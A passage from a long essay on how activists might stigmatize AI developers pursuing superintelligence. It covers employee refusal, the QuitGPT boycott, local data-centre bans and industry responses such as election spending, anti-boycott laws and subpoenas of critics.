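Tobacco companies have told shareholders that their image makes it harder to recruit, and they seem to pay executives more because of it. Novak and Bilinski (2018), in *Social stigma and executive compensation*, studied top executives at large American companies from 1992 to 2012. Those in alcohol, gambling and tobacco earned about 24% more than the average executive, after adjusting for company size, performance, governance and other factors. The premium was highest in tobacco, at more than half of average pay. Executives who left these industries had 68% lower odds of finding a new job within five years, which helps explain why they wanted more money to join.

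It is hard to show that stigma causes the higher pay. Novak and Bilinski found that pay in the arms industry rose relative to pay in other industries after a gunman killed 32 people at Virginia Tech in 2007, as their theory predicts. Chen, Shen and Wang (2023) also found higher pay for managers in the three "sin" industries. But *Are there any negative career consequences for executives* found no significant premium and no lasting harm to directors' careers, and contrasts this with the American result.

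Engineers are less well known to the public than chief executives. The best evidence on ordinary workers comes from Switzerland, where *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* (Schneider, Brun and Weber, 2024) compared industries' wages with people's ratings of how immoral the industries seemed. An industry rated one standard deviation more immoral than another paid 7% to 15% more, depending on who did the rating and which industries they rated.

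A premium of 20% is therefore a fairly generous assumption for a stigmatized AI company. Suppose that Anthropic's 5,567 employees cost an average of $1 million a year each, counting shares:

5,567 × $1 million × 20% ≈ $1.1 billion a year

Anthropic has to meet $71 billion of commitments this year, mostly for computing. The $1.1 billion premium would add about 1.6% to that, or just under 5% if the average were $3 million. So the company could afford it, although $1.1 billion is about 80 times the annual cost in the worked example of divestment.

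Stigma might first raise what a company has to pay its staff. *The impact of firm prestige on executive compensation* (2026) finds that chief executives of companies on Fortune's most admired list earn about 8% less than others, apparently because they value the status. AI developers probably pay some staff less for the same reason, including people who join because they think the company is the careful one. But these figures don't cover a researcher who won't come back at any salary. If a developer depended on twenty such people, losing them could delay a training run by months while barely changing its total pay.

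### Leave, stay or never join

People take a resignation seriously because it means giving up a job. One employee who resigned over Maven told Gizmodo, "The strongest possible statement I could take against this was to leave." Someone who has left no longer needs a manager's approval to speak, and no longer contributes to work they think may kill people.

Employees who stay can reply that a resignation makes news for a week, while they can object to a particular decision before the company makes it. State of AI treated Hubinger's warning as news because he was responsible for the work and still employed. Researchers who leave also soon have no direct knowledge of the newest models. If all 546 Anthropic employees who signed the July letter had resigned instead, the company would have lost a tenth of its staff and most of the employees willing to say publicly that it might need to slow down.

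Schneider and his colleagues tested part of this worry in the laboratory. They measured how readily volunteers would lie for money when the lie hurt others. The volunteers then competed for paid work as advisers. In one version the job was to give a client dishonest advice, which also reduced a donation for malaria treatment, and in the other it was to give honest advice. The dishonest job paid more, and the people who had lied more readily were more likely to end up doing it.

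In a second experiment the total number of hired workers was fixed, so refusing could not reduce the harm, but anyone hired could give up some pay to reduce it. The more scrupulous volunteers still stayed away. This is uncomfortable for concerned AI researchers because it suggests that people avoid harmful work even when they could do some good by taking it. But people who took the harmful job gave up pay to limit the harm more often than people in a beneficial job gave up pay to add to the benefit. The reason is unclear, though the higher wages may have made it easier to be generous. A company staffed by less scrupulous people might therefore still do something about safety.

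The record so far weakens the case for staying. If Marks is right, the most senior people are already the most concerned, yet the companies have kept going. He attributes this partly to fear of "less responsible" competitors. Employees at every developer can use that fear as a reason to stay, since they can each regard another company as worse.

People who refuse to join a company in the first place have less to lose than its employees do. A doctoral student has no shares to give up, has signed no agreement with the company and doesn't have to find a new school for their children. But an employer may never learn why somebody did not apply, and will hire the next candidate, who may be nearly as good. To have much effect, refusals would therefore have to be public and come from people the companies particularly want. The academics who boycotted KAIST were effective partly because they put their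 names to a list. Someone who never joins also gives up any chance of seeing what the company does.

Staff can stay while threatening to leave. A group of researchers could promise to resign together if their company, say, let AI systems run most of its research without an outside test of its safeguards. The company would know what would trigger the resignations, and the researchers would keep working there until then. This is closer to Maven, where employees combined a petition making a precise request with a few resignations. But Google gave up only a tiny contract, while a developer that stopped automating its research would give up its main plan for staying ahead. It would resist much harder, so a promise by a dozen people would probably achieve little unless they were very hard to replace.

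### What holds people back

Researchers receive much of their pay as shares, in instalments over several years, and lose the remaining instalments if they resign. The shares also give them a reason to hope the campaign fails. Once a stock market listing lets employees sell their shares, some will be rich enough to resign without worrying about their next salary, and campaigners may find Anthropic's staff more willing to listen in 2027 than before the listing.

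Companies can also use money to discourage employees from speaking out. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had told departing employees they could lose shares they had already earned unless they signed a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI withdrew the threat within days. The next month current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic demanded "a right to warn" the public, as Barrabi (2024) reported. They asked companies not to enforce such promises against people who raise concerns about risk, and to let people report those concerns anonymously.

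The law protects reporting better than refusing. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects employees who assess or manage critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to their managers. It doesn't protect someone who only declines to do the work. American employers can generally dismiss a person for refusing a lawful task, and training a very large model is lawful. The consequences are worse for foreign staff. A worker on an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled employees, usually has no more than 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. A campaign should have lawyers and money ready for employees before it asks them to resign.

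Automation may matter more than any of these obstacles. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its own software, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that shrinking headcounts had already made it harder to organize the kind of protest that ended Maven. People still decide which experiments are worth running, and each of them becomes harder to do without as their number falls. They will lose that leverage once models can make those decisions too, so the employees most worried about self-improving AI have the least reason to wait to refuse.

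## Asking customers and host communities to refuse

A developer that automates its research will still need paying customers and somewhere to run its models. Consumers, large buyers and host towns can each refuse it. A consumer can cancel a subscription in a minute, but pays perhaps $20 a month. A business or government department may spend millions, but usually can't leave as quickly. A town's council or voters can block a data center worth billions.

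### The campaign to cancel ChatGPT

The best-known consumer boycott of an AI company began over political donations. According to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*, activists founded QuitGPT after public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports Donald Trump. The organizers said that more than 17,000 people had pledged on the campaign's website to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions or had already done so.

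The boycott grew much larger at the end of February 2026, when OpenAI signed its Pentagon contract hours after the government fell out with Anthropic. Within days, demonstrators gathered outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters (pictured in FOX 13's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026)). QuitGPT now claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken action. That figure included people who had only shared the campaign's messages (Farrant, 2026, *'Cancel ChatGPT'*), but Common Dreams reported it as the number who had cancelled or stopped using ChatGPT. SlashGear's *Cries To 'Cancel ChatGPT' Grow Over Recent Department Of Defense Deal* later gave the group's total as 2.5 million "engagements". None of these figures shows how many subscriptions OpenAI lost.

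App data is more reliable. Sensor Tower's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge amidst deal with US Department of War* (2026) estimates that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% on 28 February. Over the four days to 3 March, they averaged about three times the previous month's level. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, reached first place in Apple's App Store that weekend, and that users were posting guides to moving their accounts to it. But Sensor Tower does not give the number of uninstalls behind its percentages, and deleting an app does not cancel a subscription.

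The rush to delete ChatGPT lasted only weeks. According to Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026), uninstalls were 413% higher in March than a year earlier, and 132% higher in April. ChatGPT's audience had grown a great deal in that year, so part of the April increase came from more people having the app to delete. In May ChatGPT passed one billion monthly users, according to Particle News' *ChatGPT loses majority share as Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026).

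Claude kept what it had gained. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) shows Claude's share of the American chatbot app market rising from 1.5% in January to 13.1% in April, while ChatGPT's fell from 45.3% to 38.1%. Google's Gemini stayed at around 25%, so Claude must also have taken users from smaller apps or attracted new ones. The boycott doesn't explain all of this growth, since Claude was already among the ten most downloaded apps before the Pentagon deal. Hardly anyone seems to have given up chatbots. The market had 3.8% more daily users in April than in February, and TechRadar's *The end of the AI honeymoon?* (2026) reports that people spent 36 billion hours on these apps in the first half of 2026, about twice as many as a year earlier.

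For opponents of superintelligence, the boycott was an odd success because it sent customers to another of the strongest developers in the race. The boycotters were angry about military contracts and political donations, and they rewarded Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon's terms. The boycott may also have increased the industry's income. Particle News puts Claude's average revenue per American mobile user at about $2.76, compared with $1.74 for ChatGPT. If the people who switched are typical of each app's users, they now pay almost 60% more than before.

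QuitGPT's organizers argued that the boycott could work because the market is so competitive. That holds for a boycott of one company, but a boycott of every company pursuing superintelligence would have to ask people to use older or narrower software, or none. *The AI Resist List*, a collection of protest movements compiled by researchers, journalists and scholars, comes closer to that. It names Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT together, calls the companies behind them "empires", and treats public adoption of their products as one of nine pillars supporting them. Its complaints are about land, water, labour and political power, and superintelligence is at most a background concern.

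### What makes a boycott work

In 2003, Andrew John and Jill Klein described a built-in weakness of boycotts. One shopper's purchases make no difference to a large company, and if the boycott succeeds, people who kept buying also benefit. People join anyway, often because it feels wrong to keep buying, but that feeling is strongest while the story is in the news.

Sales data mostly supports this. In 2020 the chief executive of Goya, a food company popular with Latino families, praised Trump, prompting calls for a boycott. Jūra Liaukonytė, Anna Tuchman and Xinrong Zhu found that Goya's sales rose by 22% because Trump's supporters bought its beans in solidarity, and that the increase was gone within three weeks. They found no comparable drop in purchases among the people expected to boycott.

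The beer brand Bud Light is the famous exception. It lost more than a quarter of its sales in 2023 after conservatives objected to its promotion with a transgender influencer, and it did not soon recover them. Beer drinkers can easily switch to a nearly identical product, and their friends can see what they are drinking. Chatbot users can also switch easily, which is why Claude gained so much, but few people know which chatbot a colleague uses.

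A boycott can also succeed without doing lasting damage to sales. In 2011 Israelis organized a boycott of cottage cheese on Facebook after its price rose steeply. Igal Hendel, Saul Lach and Yossi Spiegel found that the price fell at once and was still low six years later. Producers cut the price further than the lost demand could explain, and the economists suspect the producers feared that the boycott would spread to other products or that the government would bring back price controls.

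Brayden King, a sociologist, studied boycotts of American companies between 1990 and 2005 and found that companies were more likely to give way when the boycott got a lot of press coverage and when their reputation was already declining. Sales were again not the main factor. OpenAI's behaviour in March fits this, since Altman promised changes to the Pentagon contract within days, before lost subscriptions could have shown up in the accounts.

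A consumer campaign is mostly a way of getting attention, so it needs a request the company can grant while the attention lasts. Israeli dairies could lower a price, and OpenAI could rewrite some clauses. "Stop pursuing superintelligence" is a much larger request, and a company could reasonably expect to keep its plans long after the coverage ended. A consumer boycott would do better to demand something like outside testing before the next training run.

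A boycott of ChatGPT faces a further problem that boycotts of beer and cheese don't, because most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing for it. OpenAI has begun to experiment with advertising, but for now a free user who leaves saves the company some computing. Losing free users does reduce the number of users OpenAI can claim, which matters to a company preparing to sell shares.

### Business and government buyers

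No company or government department appears to have refused a supplier for pursuing superintelligence. Buyers have turned AI companies away for other reasons. Samsung restricted chatbots in 2023 after its engineers pasted confidential code into ChatGPT, and several governments barred DeepSeek from official devices in 2025 over concerns about where the data went. A supplier can address both concerns with better security or a local server.

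The most dramatic refusal came from a customer that wanted fewer restrictions on AI. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" to punish it for limiting what the military could do with its models. Although the label was a formal mark of disgrace from the world's largest arms buyer, it did the company little visible harm, and many consumers took it as a recommendation.

A business that did object would struggle to act on its objection. A hospital that dislikes Microsoft's superintelligence team still uses Microsoft's email and spreadsheets. It could decline the AI features and keep the rest, but it would still be paying Microsoft. It could avoid a subscription by using models that anyone can download, but many of these come from Alibaba or Meta, which have also announced that they aim to build superintelligence.

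Public buyers also face a legal obstacle. In the European Union, the criteria for awarding a public contract must relate to what the authority is buying, so a city could not mark down a bidder for unrelated research. The city could, however, write the contract so that only a narrow tool qualifies, such as software that only transcribes council meetings. Universities, churches and charities in most countries are freer to choose suppliers on principle, so a campaign would probably have to start with them.

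### The revolt against data centres

Towns have refused far more than customers have. Heatmap, a climate news outlet, has asked American voters four times whether they would support or oppose a data centre near their home. In August 2025, 43% were for and 42% against. By May 2026, support had fallen to 21% and opposition had risen to 71%, according to Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise*. In August 2026, 15% were for and 75% against, including 61% who were strongly against. Opponents outnumbered supporters by 43 points among Republicans and by 75 among Democrats, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). Other polls find less opposition, partly because of their wording. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026),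 which let people answer "neither", found 61% against in the summer, up from 49% in the spring.

Heatmap counts more than 530 counties and towns that have acted on these views by restricting or banning data centres. Tilton (2026), in *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*, examined nearly 700 local measures, from 90-day pauses to permanent bans, and found that 84% were already in force. Only a quarter of the measures were in rural areas, where developers plan two thirds of their new sites. Rural voters also dislike data centres, by a margin of 63 points in Heatmap's poll, but they have fewer local newspapers and often learn of a project late. So far the bans may have moved construction to the countryside more than they have reduced it.

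In July Governor Kathy Hochul made New York the first state to impose a pause. Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) explains that her order stops state environmental permits for data centres able to draw 50 megawatts or more until officials finish studying the industry's effects. Hochul expects this to take about a year, though the order sets no deadline. Sites used mainly for research, education or medical care are exempt. The order therefore limits size and cost, but a university could still train a very large model.

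On 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and all but one went against the industry. More than half were in Ohio, where some towns banned sites using more than 25 megawatts and others banned data centres altogether (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial projects. The *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, reports that public opposition has stalled or blocked more than $100 billion of projects.

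### What the neighbours object to

Most of the evidence suggests that these voters were worried about things other than the AI race, so campaigners against superintelligence probably can't count them as a mass movement. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* asked opponents for their reasons in their own words. Half mentioned the resources data centres use, mainly water and energy. About a fifth mentioned quality of life, such as traffic, and a similar share mentioned costs, including utility bills. Only 14% gave a negative view of AI as a reason, according to The Washington Times (2026). Since 71% of Americans were opposed, this comes to about one adult in ten.

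Mike Greenfield, whose firm runs Heatmap's polls, told Pluribus News that opposition to data centres was "mostly about energy costs". Stephen Ansolabehere, a Harvard political scientist, thinks it is about more than that. In a November 2025 survey of 1,000 people, described in the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), he asked what a data centre would do to power prices, pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life. Beliefs about quality of life were nearly three times as closely connected to support as beliefs about any of the other four. Respondents liked a data centre better than a petrochemical plant but less than a car factory, and Ansolabehere concluded that they judged it as they would any large industrial project.

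The Annenberg survey supports the same conclusion. Opposition to local data centres rose 12 points in four months, while opinions about AI's effect on the country did not change. Heavy users of AI were much more hopeful about the technology than people who never used it, but were almost as likely to oppose a nearby data centre (60% compared with 64%).

A randomized survey by the National Security Institute contradicts Ansolabehere. The institute asked people about a data centre, a warehouse, a landfill or a nuclear power plant. It concluded that people weigh the other three on their own merits, but that when they consider a data centre they are "passing judgment on the AI industry at large". Ansolabehere's survey took place before most of the collapse in support, so both could have been right at the time. Also, few opponents live near a data centre. Only 8% of Americans say they know that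 they do, according to Fortune's *Data center opposition goes national despite only 8 percent living near one* (2026).

Change Research (2026) tried to separate the two motives by describing data centres to some voters as places that power AI, and to others as places that store and process information. Support was 35% in the first group and 37% in the second. This small gap is weak evidence that AI hardly matters, because by April 2026 most people probably thought of AI whether or not the pollster mentioned it. A better test would tell half the respondents that the site will never be used for AI.

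### Whether paying the bills would end it

Companies could remove much of the grievance with money. According to a Union of Concerned Scientists analysis described by NationofChange, regulators in seven states approved 130 transmission projects in 2024 whose only purpose was to connect data centres, and ordinary customers are paying more than 95% of the $4.3 billion cost. A bill in Congress would make data centre developers pay instead. Technology companies have signed the voluntary Ratepayer Protection Pledge to cover the costs of their own power. The Rainey Center found that 56% of voters support the pledge and 61% want Congress to make it binding.

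The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) surveyed about 3,200 people, of whom 2,642 did not support a local data centre. It asked those 2,642 what one-time tax rebate for every resident would change their minds, and the median answer was $10,000. In a county of median size, that rebate would cost $240 million, or 2.4% of the price of a $10 billion site. If it won over half of the non-supporters, about 59% of residents would be in favour, which is enough to win most referendums.

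People may ask for more or less when the money is real. But 22% of the non-supporters said they would either require more than $1 million or refuse any amount. This group, about 18% of all respondents, comes closest to holding a taboo. Campaigners don't know how many of them are thinking of superintelligence and how many are thinking of their well water.

Organizers could try to turn the larger group's practical objections into a moral one about consent, the argument that comes closest to fitting both causes. Residents of Wiscasset, Maine, learned in September 2025 of a plan for a $5 billion data centre on land the town owned. The developer has since abandoned it, but newly elected officials still proposed a moratorium, so the anger outlasted the project. Someone who resents a company for secretly making plans for their town may also be ready to resent it for pursuing superintelligence without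 the public's consent.

The case against joining the two causes is that it could weaken the one that is winning. The opposition holds together because Republicans, Democrats and people who use AI every day can agree about noise and electricity. They don't agree about superintelligence, and some supporters of a ban would leave a movement that talked about human extinction. Joining the causes could also create legal problems, because an American zoning board generally has to base a refusal on effects such as traffic, noise or water use, and a court may overturn a refusal based on dislike of the applicant's research.

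Local bans can also send data center construction elsewhere. ITIF, a think tank that wants more data centers built, reports in *Data Centers Are Americans' Least Favored Form of Development* that support for them is substantially lower in the United States than in other countries. A developer that gave up on Ohio might build in Abu Dhabi, where residents don't vote on the matter. The move would take time, which has some value to people who want superintelligence delayed, but it would not add to the stigma on the company.

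Voters, unlike zoning boards, don't have to give reasons for their decisions, and some communities in Illinois put advisory questions on their November ballots. Such a question is not binding, but it could ask residents whether they would accept a data centre that paid all its own power and water costs if a company meant to use it to build AI that outperforms all humans. A large "no" vote would show politicians a norm against building superintelligence that cheaper electricity could not remove. If most voted "yes", campaigners would know that residents had objected only to the costs.

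## Preparing for the industry's response

AI companies and their investors spent tens of millions of dollars trying to influence the congressional elections held on the same night that voters rejected the data centre industry in 40 of 41 local measures. Political spending is one form of counter-mobilization, the response of a stigmatized industry. Industries tend to dispute the evidence first, then fund friendly politicians. Lawsuits and pressure on individual critics usually follow, and by then the industry is describing its business as a public service.

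Much of the industry's response is ordinary advocacy. Companies are entitled to argue that their critics are wrong, and campaigners who call every reply a plot will lose fair-minded listeners.

### Doubt

In late 1953 American newspapers reported that cigarette tar had caused tumours when scientists painted it on mice. Within weeks the heads of the main cigarette companies met and hired a public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton. On 4 January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They said there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer, accepted "an interest in people's health as a basic responsibility", and promised to pay for research.

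Their Tobacco Industry Research Committee hired reputable scientists and funded research for decades, much of it on other possible causes of cancer. In 1969 an executive at Brown & Williamson, a cigarette company, explained the strategy in a memo: "Doubt is our product." In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had conspired to deceive the public.

In 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero compared 106 review articles on passive smoking and found that their conclusions differed greatly depending on whether the authors had ties to the tobacco industry. Of the 31 reviews whose authors had such ties, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75.

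AI companies pay for a large part of the research on their own products. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found that about 70% of new AI doctorates went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004, and that companies built 96% of the largest models in 2021. Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla found that, at four leading universities, more than half of the AI professors whose funding they could trace had taken money from large technology companies.

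These figures show dependence but don't establish bias. Nobody seems to have repeated Barnes and Bero's comparison for AI, that is, sorted papers on catastrophic risk by who paid their authors. The result might surprise campaigners, because some of the gravest warnings come from developers' employees, such as Evan Hubinger. A sceptic of superintelligence would say that industry money leads researchers to exaggerate the danger.

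The best evidence of something like the tobacco industry's strategy concerns research on AI and jobs. In December 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms, and that a member of its economics team had left, complaining that the team was turning into an advocacy arm. OpenAI replied that it had expanded the team's scope. Withholding a finding is different from paying someone to contradict it, but outsiders can't detect either without help from insiders.

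Companies can fairly say that much of the research would not exist without their computers and data. It is also uncertain whether anyone can build or control a superintelligence, whereas the cigarette companies disputed evidence that kept getting stronger. Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that fears of human extinction were misplaced, and he plainly believed it. Expressing such doubts is ordinary advocacy when the doubters disclose who pays them and are free to publish results their funders dislike.

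### Political spending

The cryptocurrency industry set the modern example of using election spending against political opponents. Its main super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates, is called Fairshake. In 2024 it spent about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio and took credit for his defeat. Other politicians could see the risk of opposing the industry. Fairshake also gives smaller sums to candidates who are certain to win, which rewards loyalty and improves its record. White (2026) reports in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake backed the winner in 86 of 93 races in 2026, but in only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Brown ran again that year and won despite $64 million of crypto money.

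Leading the Future, a network of AI super PACs, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan 2026), the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife were also among the biggest donors. The network wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its supporters argue that differing state rules would hold back innovation.

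Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law and ran for Congress. The network spent more than $8 million against him in the Democratic primary. One of its ads attacked Bores, who used to work for the data company Palantir, over the company's contracts with immigration enforcement, although a Palantir founder was among the network's backers. Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, spent even more to support him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the total for this primary at $21.3 million.

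The money may have helped to defeat Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

After that, the network mostly avoided close contests. Sledge calculated in late October that AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races. Leading the Future even gave $200,000 to help a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). The most it spent in a competitive general election was about $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline."

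Michigan's Senate race is the most interesting result for opponents of superintelligence. In October Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate, called for a ban on superintelligent AI and on recursive self-improvement. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that he won, although Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, spent just over $1 million on his opponent.

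Campaigners should not read too much into these defeats. Democrats won control of Congress, so many Republicans in close races would have lost no matter who paid for their ads. The groups that want more regulation also backed losing candidates. Public First's network spent $960,000 supporting an Alabama Republican in a primary, and the candidate lost in November.

AI super PACs together spent $79 million on congressional races, and less than half of it came from Leading the Future. Anthropic, itself an AI developer, provided some of the money on the other side. In February it gave $20 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the Public First network, explaining that good policy "means more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less" (Anthropic, 2026). It gave another $20 million in July. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the group from spending the company's gifts on elections,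 but Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million without that limit. By the end of June the group had raised more than $80 million from all its donors, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

Anthropic wants this money to promote transparency rules, export controls on chips and targeted regulation of the nearest risks. None of these policies would stop anyone from building superintelligence. A campaign that took money from Public First Action would be relying on a company it meant to stigmatize, and Leading the Future could say that the campaign served one developer's interests.

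Trade unions and environmental groups, like companies, openly donate to candidates who agree with them, and this is ordinary politics, but concealing donations is different. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis, the network routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

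### Boycott laws and antitrust suits

Texas's SB 13, passed in 2021, barred state investment funds and government bodies from investing in or contracting with companies that "boycott" the energy industry. Jones Day's *Federal Court Finds Texas Energy Anti-Boycott Statute Unconstitutional* explains that a boycott meant any action without an "ordinary business purpose" that was intended to penalize energy companies, harm them or limit business with them. Texas listed BlackRock and several European banks as boycotters, and in 2024 a state school fund withdrew $8.5 billion that BlackRock managed.

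Supporters of the Texas law said investors were threatening the state's core industry for ideological reasons. A state can reasonably choose not to hire a firm that works against its economy. But Daniel Garrett and Ivan Ivanov estimated that this law and a similar one protecting gun makers cost Texas towns and agencies $303 million to $532 million in extra interest on bonds sold in the laws' first eight months, because large banks had left the market.

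In February 2026 a federal judge struck down SB 13, ruling that it was too vague and that it punished companies for "all manner of protected expression concerning fossil fuels", according to Bloomberg Law's *Texas’ Fossil Fuel Investment Boycott Ban Struck Down by Judge* (2026). Higher courts may disagree. By the time of the ruling, the law had been in effect for more than four years, and BlackRock had already won back the state's leaders while investing in data centres and the gas plants that power them, as Bernd describes in *How BlackRock Became Texas’ Comeback Kid* (2026).

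No state appears to have passed such a law for AI companies yet, but one that wanted data centres would only have to change a few words in an existing law. Under the exception for ordinary business purposes, a fund that excluded OpenAI because of its debts might then be safe, but a fund that said it found the company disgraceful would not. The federal fair-banking order already gives American banks a similar reason to keep quiet about their motives.

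Antitrust law is a more lasting threat. In November 2024 Texas and other Republican-led states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that the fund managers had used their shares in competing coal companies to make all of them produce less, which raised the price of coal. In August 2025 the judge let most of the case proceed. The evidence of coordination he accepted as plausible was mostly ordinary investor activism. The managers had joined climate initiatives, made parallel public commitments, talked to coal executives and voted alike on disclosure, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Shareholder Engagement Considerations in light of Texas v. Blackrock* (2025).

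Vanguard settled in February 2026 for $29.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. It also promised not to use divestment, or the threat of it, to improve companies' behaviour, according to *Vanguard Settles on ESG* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). BlackRock and State Street are still fighting the suit, which State Street calls "baseless and without merit".

The states' theory could easily extend to AI. A pension fund persuaded by the universal ownership argument would want every developer to slow down. If several such funds pressed Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon to train fewer models, a state could allege that the common owners of competing companies were restricting output. Exclusion is safer in this respect, because a fund that has sold its shares has no votes to coordinate. Like an insurer, the fund should still decide alone and record its own reasons.

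On 18 September 2026 four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California. Huamani (2026) explains their argument in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Six days earlier Dario Amodei had published his essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis had publicly agreed with him the same day. The subscribers say this amounted to a deal among competitors to improve their products more slowly. They also cite the letter that AI employees signed in July.

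The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Their lawyer warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between companies governed its safety. The industry did not arrange this suit but may benefit from it, because any developer that doesn't want to slow down can now say its lawyers won't allow a joint pause. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering safety talks. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for one, and Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant it.

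The case is relevant to how campaigners word their requests. A pledge to pause "if our rivals do" is easier to get than an unconditional one, but it is closer to what the subscribers call an agreement. Campaigners can avoid the problem by asking each company for something it can do alone, and asking lawmakers for any rule that has to bind all of them.

### Pressure on critics

In 1991 Paul Fischer, a doctor in Georgia, reported that six-year-olds recognized Joe Camel, R.J. Reynolds's cartoon mascot for Camel cigarettes, about as well as the Disney Channel's logo. The company subpoenaed his records for a lawsuit in which he was not a party, seeking the children's names and telephone numbers. After a court sided with Fischer, the company tried to get the records through Georgia's open-records law.

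In 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits, including the Future of Life Institute, according to NBC News. It did so during its lawsuit with Elon Musk, a co-founder who was trying to stop it from becoming a conventional company. A sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena to the home of Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at a small group, Encode, during dinner. OpenAI sought his private messages about California's AI safety bill, which Encode was supporting. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog, the Midas Project, said OpenAI wanted a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had talked to about the company's restructuring. He later said insurers had refused to cover the group because of the subpoena.

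OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk, that subpoenas are routine in litigation, and that the company wanted to know who was funding its critics. This is partly fair, because Musk was a competitor who had given the Future of Life Institute millions of dollars in 2015, and a defendant may ask whether he was behind a campaign against it. But OpenAI didn't need a nonprofit's messages about a state bill to find out whether Musk was funding the group. Encode and the Midas Project both said that he didn't fund them.

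Foreign funds that drop American companies can face pressure from the US government. When Norway's oil fund sold its shares in Caterpillar in August 2025, the State Department said it was "very troubled" and that the decision seemed to rest on illegitimate claims against the company and Israel. Senator Lindsey Graham suggested tariffs on countries whose funds do this and visa bans for the people who run the funds. According to Jewish Insider's *Norwegian government puts sovereign wealth fund’s ethics council on hold*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer also pressed Oslo before parliament paused new exclusions. The article relies on one unnamed source for this, and Norwegian politicians had their own reasons for the pause.

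The threat was credible, though. Reuters reported that 52.4% of the fund's assets, about $1 trillion, were in the United States. Knut Kjaer, the fund's first chief executive, worried that a hostile government might impose capital controls or confiscate the assets.

Governments routinely defend their exporters, so a diplomatic complaint is ordinary, but threatening to seize savings or refuse visas over an investment decision is coercion. No large fund has excluded an American AI developer, so nobody knows how the US government would react. Its reaction could be stronger than it was over Caterpillar, because officials care much more about AI than about bulldozers.

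### National security and safety pledges

SEB, a large Swedish bank, announced in early 2021 that its funds would no longer invest in arms makers. A little over a year later, after Russia invaded Ukraine, it let several funds invest in them again. Investors had begun to see the same weapons as protection. Kjaer told Reuters that "Freedom is more important than ESG" (environmental, social and governance standards).

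AI developers use the same argument about China. Google cited global competition when it dropped its promise not to use AI for weapons. Anthropic also uses the argument, although it asks for more regulation. It gave money to Public First Action partly so that the group could "ensure America leads the AI race". A campaign against superintelligence can therefore expect to hear about China both from companies that want more regulation and from those that oppose it.

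The argument about China deserves an answer, since a Chinese government with a superintelligence could be dangerous. It is ordinary advocacy for a company to use the argument to explain why a limit should bind everyone, but some companies use it to refuse any limit. Campaigners can tell the two apart by asking whether the company would accept a verified limit that also applied to China, and what it has done to bring one about.

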